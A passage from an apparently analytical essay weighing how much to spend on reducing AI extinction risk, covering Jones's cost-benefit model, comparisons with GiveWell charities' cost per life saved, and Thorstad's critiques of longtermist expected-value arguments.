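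People should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. Jones writes this as the first-order condition

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV.

The left side is the benefit of a little more consumption. The right side is the fall in risk from a little more spending, multiplied by V, the value of the person's remaining life, and by β, which discounts it because it lies in the future. Multiplying both sides by x, dividing by u′(c) × c, and writing s for the share of income spent on safety gives

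s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending, which is what the previous section called tractability. For a rough answer, Jones sets it at 0.01, the same as the old 80,000 Hours guess. He sets the risk at 1%. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times the average American's annual consumption of $56,000, so

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

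American GDP is about $28 trillion on Jones's figures, so 1.8% is about $500 billion a year. He gets much larger answers with the full model.

| Assumption | Best share of GDP to spend each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
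| Value of a statistical life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Jones then ran 10 million simulations, each with different values for the main assumptions. He drew the initial risk from anywhere between 0% and 2%, the share of it that could be removed from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, but in 33.1% of the simulations it was zero. These results depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they don't show that there is a one-in-three chance that spending is pointless. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and zero was best in only 12.8% of simulations.

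### When to spend nothing

Spending nothing is best if even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. At x = 0, the risk falls at a rate of αNφδ₀, so the condition is

αN × φδ₀βV ÷ u′(y) < 1,

where y is income. Everything after αN is the willingness to pay, the most it would be worth paying to remove all the removable risk. Jones approximates αN as ξ × T, where T is now the number of years until the risk arrives, and gets

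ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1.

In Jones's baseline, a life is worth about 120 years of consumption instead of 180, because the person will be ten years older when the risk arrives and because he discounts the future. Multiplying half of a 1% risk by 120 gives a willingness to pay of 0.6 of a year's GDP. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is justified. If the risk is only 0.1%, the left side is 0.3 and the best amount to spend is zero.

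The superforecasters' risk estimate of 0.38% gives 1.14, barely above the threshold for spending anything. Jones's approximation is a little low, and the exact formula gives 1.6 (and 4.2 for the baseline). But the superforecasters' estimate covers the period to 2100, while Jones assumes the risk arrives in about ten years. If the risk over the next decade is only 0.05%, the exact formula gives about 0.2, and someone who shares the superforecasters' view should spend nothing this decade.

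### Counting all ten years

This calculation seems to contain a mistake, at least in the March 2025 version of Jones's paper. His figure for willingness to pay implies that removing all the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP, which is more than twice as much, and it removes only two-thirds of the removable risk.

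Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates how far the risk falls, but he weighs the lost consumption as if people gave it up for one year. We can check this without the model. Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, would lower each person's risk of death by 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million per statistical life, that reduction is worth $25,000, less than the $85,000 spent.

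The first dollars do slightly better than that, but not well enough to be worth spending. If we count the cost in all ten years, we have to divide the exact baseline figure of 4.2 by ten, so the first dollar buys only 42 cents' worth of safety. The best amount to spend in Jones's own baseline is then zero. The same correction would lower the other results in the table, and zero would be the best amount in far more of the simulations.

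This doesn't show that safety spending is a waste, because the baseline also rests on a very pessimistic assumption about what money can do. On Jones's curve, the first billion dollars removes only slightly more risk than the hundredth. Funders who choose the best projects first should expect their early spending to achieve much more. The rough calculation does allow for this. Once corrected, its 1.8% is a total for the decade, or 0.18% of GDP a year. That is about $50 billion a year, still around 50 times what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI in 2026.

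Shulman and Thornley are more optimistic about how much spending would reduce the risk. On Jones's baseline curve, their $400 billion, about 1.4% of a year's GDP, would lower it by only 0.005 percentage points. They assume a reduction of at least 0.1 points, or 20 times as much, although their money also goes to pandemics and nuclear war, where risk may be easier to reduce. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can therefore support anything from no spending to tens of billions of dollars a year, depending on how effective the spending would be, which nobody has measured.

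In an interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026), Jones said he couldn't give the exact number but thought it was at least 1% of GDP. With the correction, the rough calculation reaches 1% of GDP only if a 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by about 0.06% of its size, instead of 0.01%. An effect that large isn't absurd, but it needs an argument to support it.

### One death and everyone's death

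The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks to individuals. The EPA says its rules typically lower people's risk of death by up to 1 in 1,000 a year. A 1% risk over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, so the probability itself isn't far outside the usual range.

The bigger difference is that everyone would die together. Jones, like Shulman and Thornley, treats that as the sum of many separate deaths. But someone who buys a smoke detector expects their children and their country to carry on whether or not it works. Many people would pay more to prevent a disaster that would end both as well, so the sum may be too low. Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025) also raises catastrophes that don't kill anyone, such as an extreme concentration of political power. The price people put on avoiding death doesn't measure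 what they would pay to avoid living under a permanent dictatorship.

The answer also depends on how good life will be if humanity survives. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) assumes that survivors will prosper indefinitely, and finds that people should be willing to give up 70% or more of their yearly consumption to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Jones is cautious on this point, because his $10 million leaves out any such benefits from AI.

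Jones supports his large numbers by comparing AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans cut back their economic activity enough to lose nearly 4% of GDP. He suggests that people who accepted that loss might pay a similar amount to avoid a risk from AI that many experts consider at least as large. He admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount.

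Lashkari adds that Covid clearly caused deaths and that people knew what they were giving up by taking precautions, while the deaths AI might cause and the sacrifices needed to prevent them are more speculative. People who stayed at home also protected themselves more than they protected strangers. A country that pays for AI safety protects everyone, including countries that pay nothing, so each government has a reason to let others pay. Shulman and Thornley would have countries share the cost, but that requires an agreement.

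Lashkari thinks climate change may be a better comparison. He puts American spending on preventing it at about 0.6% to 1.2%, presumably of GDP, even though its risks are easier to predict. This shows what the US has been willing to pay, but it may be spending too little on both problems.

### Paying for safety and slowing AI

Jones (2025) models safety as something a country can buy without affecting how quickly AI develops. Lashkari doubts that the two can be separated, because most proposals for reducing the risk would also change AI development. For example, requiring a model to pass a long safety test delays its release. People then wait longer for its benefits, and safety budgets don't include that loss.

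Jones (2023) models that trade-off in *The AI Dilemma*. He assumes that AI makes the economy grow quickly but adds a risk of extinction every year it runs, and that people can switch it off and keep the gains. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, an essay that explains the paper to non-economists, sets out his rule. People should run AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the annual risk. Americans now value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, they should run it until that figure reaches ten. If the risk is 2%, the threshold is five, and the current figure is already above it, so they should never start.

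How long it takes to reach ten depends on how much people benefit from getting richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing, they should run AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, with a risk of about 4%. Economists use both assumptions, and we won't learn which is right from research on AI safety.

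The essay also considers a six-month pause, assuming AI would bring 30% growth and a 1% annual risk. Even if the pause cut that annual risk by a tenth, it would make people better off only if extra wealth kept adding a lot to their wellbeing. Otherwise they would lose more from the delay than they gained in safety. The author later found a coding error in a related calculation of the ideal pause length, so these results warrant some caution.

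Faster growth may not be the main benefit that people lose if AI is delayed. Jones found that much larger risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality, because AI could then save lives as well as end them. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year through better medicine. Counting only the lives of people alive today, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than about 1 in 800. A donor who funds a campaign to slow AI has to believe that each year of delay would have an effect of that size, but this requirement doesn't apply to funding research that causes no delay.

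## Compared with saving lives now

A project can pass a government's cost-benefit test and still be a poor use of a donor's money. The US government will spend up to about $10 million to prevent one expected death, while good health charities save a child for about $5,000. If an AI safety programme prevented one expected death for every $1 million, it would easily pass the government's test, but a donor could save about 200 children by giving the same $1 million to those charities.

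The gap is this wide because the government's figure reflects what Americans, who are rich, would pay for their own safety. Malaria mostly kills children whose families and governments have little to spend on preventing it, so there are still cheap ways to save them. The US government also counts mainly American deaths, whereas a donor can fund work in any country.

### How GiveWell estimates the cost of a life

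A malaria net costs about $6 to supply, but most children who receive one would have survived without it. Nets also tear, mosquitoes develop resistance to the insecticide, and some families don't use the nets every night. GiveWell (2021) accounts for all of this, for the local death rate, and for the chance that someone else would have supplied the nets anyway. According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, the grants it directed to nets in 2022–2024 saved a life for every $5,500 on average. Its other three top programmes cost between $3,500 and $4,500 per life saved.

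GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023) works through an example from Nigeria, where a charity gives children preventive medicine in the months when malaria spreads fastest. Each monthly course costs $1.37 and a child gets 4.4 courses on average, for a total of about $6. About 70% of malaria deaths happen in those months, and the medicine prevents 46% of those deaths, or about a third of the year's total. After accounting for the local death rate and what other funders would have done, GiveWell estimates a cost of about $3,000 per life saved, or one life for every 500 children treated.

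The cost of saving a life depends heavily on the death rate. When GiveWell made grants for the same medicine in two countries in 2020, it expected to save a life for $2,000 in Burkina Faso and $8,000 in Chad, mostly because malaria killed more children in Burkina Faso.

### The benchmark and the lower threshold

Some of the programmes GiveWell considers raise incomes instead of saving lives, so it needs a common unit to compare them. Its benchmark is the good done by giving cash to people who live on $2.15 a day, counting only what they can then buy. On GiveWell's figures, about $330 given this way does as much good as doubling one such person's consumption for a year. A programme that scores six times the benchmark does that much good for about $55.

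To score a programme that saves lives, GiveWell has to decide how many of these doublings a child's life is worth. It bases the answer on its staff's values and on a survey of people similar to those its programmes reach. Donors with other values could rank the programmes differently.

GiveWell sets its threshold where it expects to be able to fund everything above it. The threshold was eight times the benchmark in November 2025 (GiveWell 2025). GiveWell lowered it to six in 2026 because it expected to have more money, not because its existing programmes had become worse.

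But an extra dollar may do less good than the average dollar. GiveWell estimates its 2025 grants averaged about 16 times the benchmark. If a programme at 16 times the benchmark saves a life for $5,000, one at six times the benchmark saves a life for about $13,000. Berger says the cost of saving a life could rise to $15,000.

### The break-even reduction in risk

At $5,000 per life, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. That is roughly what GiveWell expects from the money it has sent to malaria programmes so far, which it estimates at over 200,000 deaths averted for over $1 billion. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so $1 billion spent on AI would save as many in expectation if it lowered the probability of extinction by

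200,000 ÷ 8.2 billion = 0.0024 percentage points,

or about 1 in 41,000. At $15,000 per life, $1 billion saves about 67,000 people, and the break-even reduction falls to 0.0008 percentage points.

The table shows what share of the total risk the money would have to remove, using the medians from the forecasting tournament and a higher estimate of 10%.

| Probability of extinction from AI | Share $1 billion must remove to match charities at $5,000 per life | Share at $15,000 per life |
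|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.024% | 0.008% |
| 3% (AI experts) | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 0.64% | 0.21% |

Even if the superforecasters are right about the risk, removing less than a hundredth of it would be enough to justify spending $1 billion. Plausible assumptions about what the money would achieve give very different answers about whether it could remove that much. The two calculations that follow are illustrations, not published estimates.

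The pessimistic one uses Jones's baseline, in which spending a year's American GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. American GDP was about $29 trillion in 2024. At the start of Jones's curve, the first $1 billion lowers the risk by

0.69 × 0.5% × ($1 billion ÷ $29 trillion) = 1.2 in 10 million,

where 0.5% is the part of the risk that money can remove, and 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2, which comes from the exponential shape of the curve. That saves about 1,000 lives in expectation, at $1 million each, which is 200 times what the health charities need. Only about 40 of those lives would be American. A government that counted nobody else would be paying about $25 million for each, and the project would fail even its own test.

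In the optimistic calculation, the risk of extinction from AI is 10%, and spending $1 billion removes a hundredth of that risk. The probability of extinction then falls by 0.1 percentage points, which saves 8.2 million lives in expectation, at about $120 each. The health charities spend about 40 times as much per life saved.

The two results differ by a factor of more than 8,000. The higher probability accounts for a factor of ten, and the rest comes from the assumption about what money can achieve. Studying what grants achieve is therefore a better way to learn which result is closer to the truth than refining the estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

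Jones's figure probably understates what the first dollars can do, because it is close to an average over a whole year's GDP. That sum is 29,000 times as large and would have to pay for many mediocre projects as well as the good ones.

The cost per life saved depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Suppose, as in Jones's baseline, that spending $29 trillion would remove a quarter of a percentage point of risk. Suppose also that the world has already spent $1 billion, and that each doubling of spending removes the same amount of risk. Going from $1 billion to $29 trillion takes about 15 doublings, so each one removes about 0.017 points. The next $1 billion, which is the first doubling, then saves about 1.4 million lives, at roughly $700 each instead of $1 million. Nobody has shown that returns follow this curve either, and early spending could achieve very little if researchers are working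 on the wrong problems.

### How solid the estimates are

GiveWell calls its numbers "extremely rough", and some have changed a lot. It used to base its benchmark on a cash programme run by the charity GiveDirectly, until it concluded from new research that the programme was three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought. In 2011 it found errors in a standard reference work on health in poor countries that made one published estimate wrong by a factor of about 100 (GiveWell 2017), and it has done its own analyses since.

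The history of claims about malaria nets is a reason to doubt the $120 figure. The charity Nothing But Nets once claimed that a $10 net could save a life, but GiveWell's figure, after all its corrections, is $5,500. Nobody has been able to correct the optimistic AI estimate in the same way. Some of the $1 billion in that estimate would presumably fund research that companies would have done themselves, or methods that fail with more capable systems. Donors can't tell whether such corrections would raise the cost per life to $500 or to $50,000.

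This doesn't make the pessimistic estimate right, but we can be much more confident that $1 billion for health charities would save between 50,000 and 500,000 people than that the same sum for AI safety would save any particular number.

### Years of life

Counting lives gives saving a toddler the same weight as saving an 80-year-old. Malaria mostly kills young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. If each saved child lives another 60 years, 200,000 of them gain 12 million years. If everyone died tomorrow, the average person would lose a little over 30 years, for a total of roughly 270 billion. The break-even reduction in risk is then about 0.0045 percentage points, nearly twice the earlier figure. The correction would be smaller if advanced AI helped people live much longer, because adults and children would both gain the extra years.

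Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated, in years of life, what reducing existential risk is worth to people already alive. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, spread evenly, or 1 in 10,000 each year. He also assumed that spending $1 billion in a year would remove a hundredth of that year's risk. The world had 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so extinction would shorten their lives by an average of 32.5 years.

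Lewis's model gave a cost of between $1,500 and $26,000 per year of life saved, with a mean of $9,200. The mean is probably too pessimistic for a donor who chooses by expected value, because Lewis expected $1 billion to save around 330,000 years of life, or about $3,000 per year. The mean is presumably higher because the simulations in which money achieves little raise it.

Either figure compares badly with global health. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) puts the foundation's bar for health grants at a year of healthy life per $100. In 2018, Lewis thought reducing existential risk was a better buy than extra healthcare in rich countries, but unlikely to be the best buy for someone who cares only about people alive now.

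But Lewis was estimating existential risk in general, and he took his assumption about how much spending reduces that risk from a paper on biosecurity. He regarded both the risk estimate and the assumption as cautious. If AI alone poses a 1% risk over the next decade, the annual risk is ten times his figure, and the cost falls from $3,000 to about $300 per year of life. If the risk over the decade is 10%, the cost is about $30, well below Coefficient Giving's bar. Lewis accepted that people who thought the risk unusually high, or unusually easy to reduce, might find their best opportunities in reducing it.

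The date of the catastrophe also matters to someone who counts only present people. Most people alive now will have died by 2090, so extinction in that year would take much less from them than extinction in 2030. The forecasts in the table run to 2100, so the later part of that risk should get less weight, and the money has to remove a larger share of the total risk than the table suggests.

### A comparison from 2022

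Lifland (2022), in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, compared AI directly with GiveWell's charities, again counting only the people alive now. He started from the old 80,000 Hours guess, which he read as meaning that an extra $100 million a year would remove 1% of the risk from AI. He assumed that the spending would last 30 years, for a total of $3 billion, and took the risk to be 10%, following Ord. With eight billion people in the world, that gives

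$3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 1% × 10%) = $375 per life,

compared with $4,500 for GiveWell's charities at the time. By similar methods he estimated $1,000 per life for reducing biological risks and $1,250 for preventing nuclear war. For animal welfare he put the cost of doing as much good as saving one human life at $450, a figure that depends heavily on how much weight animals get.

Lifland called work on AI risk and bed nets roughly equal in cost-effectiveness. He could have concluded that work on AI risk was 12 times as cost-effective, but he thought many of his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. He was arguing against people who said AI risk would clearly be a priority even if future generations didn't matter.

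One of the essays he criticised was by Scott Alexander, who worked out a break-even of his own. Alexander calculated that a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse is worth about 7,000 lives, and that saving that many through GiveWell's charities would cost $30 million. He thought that $30 million spent on existential risk could probably do much better than one in a million. Lifland wasn't so sure. Someone had proposed a fund that would spend between $100 million and $1 billion to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. If that took the full $1 billion, the fund would be only about three times as cost-effective as Alexander's break-even, and an estimate this uncertain could easily be wrong by that much.

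### Diminishing returns in both causes

A reader of Lifland's essay made what may be the best objection to his estimate of $375 per life. The first $1 billion spent on existential risk might be very cost-effective, he wrote, but the world will probably spend tens of billions over the coming decades, and a new donation comes on top of that. He guessed that returns at that point would be 10 to 100 times lower. On Lifland's figures, the cost would then be between $3,750 and $37,500 per life, so reducing AI risk might cost slightly less per life than bed nets or about eight times as much.

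Another reader had helped build models in which AI safety spending also helped people alive now more cost-effectively than GiveWell's charities, but only for about the first $3 billion. Coefficient Giving alone expects to have committed about half that sum to AI between 2024 and 2026.

Returns fall in global health too, though probably more slowly. GiveWell is more than doubling its grants in 2026, while the good done by its last dollar falls by about a quarter. If each doubling of AI safety spending removes the same amount of risk, tripling the budget cuts the effect of the next dollar by two-thirds. Coefficient Giving expects programmes that deliver nets and vaccines to grow more easily than the research and advocacy it funds elsewhere. The need also remains large. GiveWell reports that more than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries, mostly from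 preventable causes.

Coefficient Giving has halved the cost-effectiveness it requires of health grants. The old bar was equivalent to a year of healthy life for $50. It lowered the bar because it expects more money to reach these programmes in the coming years, though it warns that the money may not arrive. If it does, AI safety will compare more favourably with health grants, unless opportunities in AI safety get worse even faster.

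### What short timelines do to other causes

Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so even if AI were certain to end the disease in five years, around three million people would die of it first. Some people nevertheless argue that health work is pointless if advanced AI is only a few years away, because AI will cure malaria if it goes well and kill everyone if it goes badly. *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025) uses the same two outcomes to argue for giving to global health now. ScienceMon, a biologist, expects to be dead if AI goes badly and to have little left to give to if it goes well.

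The chance of catastrophe lowers the value of saving a child, but usually not by much. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone in ten years. A child who would otherwise live another 60 years would live another 55 on average. At a 50% chance, the average is 35 years, and a malaria net is still a good way to help. If AI goes well, a child who survives may also live much longer than 60 years, which raises the value of the net.

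Short timelines matter more when choosing between health and development programmes. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions* contrasts fast programmes, such as pain relief, with slow ones, such as education, which produce benefits for years. In one of its examples, the best fast programme does five times as much good in the first year but only a quarter as much in the long run. This would be true if the fast programme did five units of good at once and the slow one did one unit a year for 20 years. If AI is certain to make later benefits irrelevant, the fast programme is better only if this happens within five years. If there is a 50% chance that it happens after one year and otherwise never does, the slow programme still does 10.5 units of good on average, about twice as much as the fast one.

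Deworming could lose value, because much of the case for it is that treated children may earn more as adults. *Should recent ai progress change the plans of people working on global health* suggests that these gains would matter less if AI made everyone richer anyway. Medical research may also take too long. A commenter on *Should global health donors focus on R&D?* who saw a 50% chance of AGI within about four years recommended bed nets and cash transfers instead.

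However, some slow work could become more valuable. Mousa (2026), in *Coefficient Giving RFP*, invites proposals for health projects that would prepare for transformative AI. If AI can invent treatments quickly, patients in poor countries may still have to wait for clinical trials, regulators and distribution, which take years to build up. She also considers whether AI could take over the office work that poor countries now sell abroad. Their governments would then have less money for health, and the need for aid could grow.

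Conrad (2026), in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are*, thinks funders outside AI have mostly failed to plan for transformative AI. He makes grants for alternatives to meat, and he sees at least a 50% chance that transformative AI will arrive within one to six years. He argues that if AI soon solves the technical problems of growing meat from cells, funders should put more into getting regulators to allow its sale. One reader found it strange to hold such short timelines without considering a move into AI work. Conrad agreed that people should consider it, but said grantmakers usually have an advantage in the field they already know. A donor who gives through a fund has no such expertise to lose, and can move money from health to AI without retraining.

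## What future generations add

The comparisons so far count only people alive now. Longtermists think this leaves out most of what extinction would destroy. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes, which were peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought it was between the two wars, because the survivors of the less deadly one could rebuild, and their descendants might live on Earth for another billion years.

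### The size of the future

Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), put a number on this. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives for 100 years, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives, or ten thousand trillion. Lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, which is 1 in 100 million, then saves

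10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

lives in expectation, or 100 million. Bostrom considers this estimate conservative, because it ignores people who might settle in space or exist as computer programs. Including them, he gets at least 10⁵² lives.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill multiply the number of people a region could support by how long people might live there. Thorstad (2023) lists their figures in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

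| Where people live | Lives per century | Duration | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10 billion | 1 million years | 10¹⁴ |
| Solar system | 10¹⁹ | 10 billion years | 10²⁷ |
| Milky Way | 10²⁵ | 10 trillion years | 10³⁶ |

By their reckoning, the searches for dangerous asteroids in the 1980s and 1990s saved lives at an expected cost of 14 cents each.

With numbers this large, almost any reduction in risk is worth paying for. In the pessimistic calculation in the previous section, $1 billion lowered the probability of extinction by only 1.2 in 10 million, and saved living people at a cost of $1 million each. If extinction would also prevent 10¹⁶ future lives, the same reduction saves 1.2 billion of them, at less than a dollar each. A donor who accepts this reasoning hardly needs to know how effective the spending is, as long as it does more good than harm.

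### Thorstad's corrections

Thorstad thinks these calculations contain three mistakes. He grants for the sake of argument that future lives count as much as present ones and that donors should choose by expected value. He later published the argument in the journal *Ethics* as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024).

One mistake is to confuse a fall in this century's risk with a fall in the total risk over the whole future. A grant made today may change this century's risk, but it can't do much about the risk hundreds of thousands of years from now. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century. The chance of surviving 100 centuries is then about 1 in 4.9 billion, and removing this century's risk raises it only to 1 in 3.9 billion. Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives depends on a fall in the total risk over ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million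 chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to be below about 1.8 in a million per century, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than 20%.

Another mistake is to ignore background risk, the existential risk from all other sources and later periods. If AI poses a 10% risk this century and nothing else threatens humanity for the next million years, removing the AI risk adds 1,000 centuries on average, a tenth of the 10,000 at stake. But if other dangers pose a 10% risk in every later century, people who survive this one can expect only about ten centuries, including this one, so removing the AI risk adds about one.

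Thorstad shows how much this can matter using a well-known estimate that $250 billion spent on biosecurity could save a year of life for as little as 13 cents. The estimate assumed that Earth would have a population of ten billion for a million years unless a biological catastrophe killed everyone. With a total risk of 20% per century, the lowest cost per year of life rises to $50. If the spending lowers biological risk only in this century, that cost rises to $250, compared with about $100 for good health charities.

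Thorstad's third complaint is that the estimates assume the population will grow to fill whatever space is available. For decades, birth rates in most rich countries have been too low to replace the population, and demographers expect the world's population to stop growing by 2100. If four billion people are born in one generation, and each later generation is four-fifths the size of the one before, only 20 billion people will be born from then on. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, who assume 1.66 births per woman and expect 20 to 30 billion future lives. On that projection, the number of lives lost to extinction would be about four times the number of people alive today. With Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ lives, it would be about a million times the number alive today.

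This correction seems weaker than the other two, because it depends on a recent trend continuing for many centuries. Thorstad doubts that religious groups with large families, or technology that makes it easier to raise children, will reverse the trend. But he acknowledges that digital minds could be programmed to expand. If he is right that the future population will be small, there is an odd consequence for people who accept Bostrom's argument, who may have as much reason to campaign for larger families as to prevent extinction.

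### Why high risk weakens the argument

Background risk also leads to a surprising result, which Thorstad derives in *High risk, low reward* from a model by Toby Ord. Suppose each century of human life is worth v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. If we count a century only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r.

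At a risk of 20%, this is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later risks. It raises humanity's chance of surviving the century by f × r. If humanity survives, it gets this century and the expected value of the later ones, which is v + v(1 − r) ÷ r, or v ÷ r. The project is therefore worth

f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v.

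The level of risk cancels out because a higher risk makes the project more likely to prevent a catastrophe but shortens the future it saves in the same proportion. Halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether that risk is 20% or 2%, and removing all of it is worth one century.

The case for people who think the risk is high looks even worse if we compare equal reductions in percentage points, which someone might consider fairer than comparing halving a large risk with halving a small one. Lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth half a century if it starts at 2%, but only a twentieth of a century if it starts at 20%. An advocate who warns of a terrible risk in every century therefore weakens the argument from the size of the future.

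Thorstad finds the same pattern if later centuries are better than this one. Suppose the value of a century grows steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times the first. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth as much as 50 centuries like this one if the risk is 0.2% per century, but only half a century if it is 20%. If all centuries are equally valuable and the risk starts at 20%, a project that lowered it by a tenth in every century forever would be worth only about 0.56 of a century.

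If humanity survives this century and faces a constant 20% risk of extinction per century after that, it can expect to last five centuries, including this one. With a population of ten billion, that is 5 trillion years of life, compared with the roughly 270 billion years that people alive today have left. Counting future generations therefore makes preventing extinction about 18 times as valuable, even with risk this high. On the pessimistic calculation, though, spending $1 billion would still save a year of life for about $1,700, while health charities do it for less than $100.

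### The time of perils

Advocates can recover the large numbers if existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level once humanity survives the present period, as the time of perils hypothesis holds. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later century. If humanity survives this century, it can then expect to last about 1,000 more. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, adds 2% of that, or 20 centuries, on average. If the risk stayed at 20% in every later century, the same cut would add a tenth of a century.

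If the danger lasts for N centuries, Thorstad's formula for the value of the project is

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S,

where S is the value of the safe future. The first part is the benefit during the dangerous centuries, which is never more than f × v. The second is the benefit from a better chance of reaching safety. The table uses this formula to give the value, in centuries, of removing a tenth of a 20% risk.

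| Risk per century after the danger ends | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 27 | 0.1 |

The period of danger has to be short as well as temporary. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who has the same chance every day for a year. The first has good reason to spend a lot on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and may as well enjoy the time they have.

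If the danger lasts only one century, a higher risk makes reducing it more valuable, as most people would expect. But humanity's future can be as long as the one Bostrom describes only if the risk in later centuries is extremely low. The risk would have to fall to about 1 in 10 million per century for humanity to last a billion years on average.

### Reasons to expect safety

The astronomer Carl Sagan, who popularised the idea of a time of perils, hoped that humanity would become wise enough to handle its own technology, and Ord hopes for something similar. Thorstad objects that neither explains how wisdom would lower the risk by so much. A world government, for example, would have at most 20 times as many people to protect as a country with 5% of the world's population. That would give it more reason to prevent extinction, but Thorstad thinks the risk would have to fall by much more than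 a factor of 20.

Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. In Aschenbrenner's model, this can eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad objects that the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas the main risks today come from new technology. He adds that safety research can produce dangerous technology too. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could also send one towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but each country would prefer to let others pay.

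Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes. But Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes this century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk from all causes. Thorstad doubts that a few settlers on Mars could hold out against an AI system that had taken control of Earth.

People who worry about AI often have another reason to expect safety, which is that AI itself could provide it. AI systems that reliably did what people intended could detect new pathogens, block hostile AI and enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* sets this argument aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. His earlier *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) also criticizes only arguments that don't appeal to AI. Neither paper therefore refutes the version of the case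 for expecting safety that matters most to AI safety funders.

One reader of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* added that AI may be a danger humanity has to survive only once. If the first superintelligent system doesn't wipe people out, a later one that tried would have to defeat the first, which would have a head start. The argument is plausible if the first system protects people, but not if it merely obeys whoever owns it.

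*Charting the precipice* (2023), by the research group Rethink Priorities, divides the idea that AI will end the time of perils into 18 premises, including that AI can solve the other existential risks and that the future will be good. Any of them could be false. AI might make people richer without making them safer, or advance bioengineering faster than people can build defences against it.

If each of the 18 premises has an 80% chance of being true given the others, the chance that all of them are true is just under 2%. Rethink Priorities doesn't defend particular probabilities and says some of the premises may be unnecessary. As with Carlsmith's steps, listing more premises can make a conclusion look less likely than it is. But Rethink Priorities thinks a low credence is reasonable, and that someone who relied on this version alone would have to base their decisions on a probability below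 1%.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, gives a reason to think AI could prolong the danger. He thinks the fundamental problem is the power superintelligent AI would give people, including the power to create other dangerous technologies. An AI system that helps anyone who asks could make that problem worse. A government might use AI to stop everyone else from building such technologies, but if nobody could ever remove that government, its rule could also be an existential catastrophe.

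### A small chance of a long future

Defenders of the argument reply that the time of perils hypothesis doesn't have to be likely. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the risk will be 20% in every century, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it will fall to 0.01% after this one. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.1 centuries in the first case and 200 in the second. The weighted average is 2.1 centuries, nearly all of it from the case they think very unlikely. In the same way, a 1% chance that people will fill the solar system adds 10²⁵ expected lives, even if the demographers are probably right.

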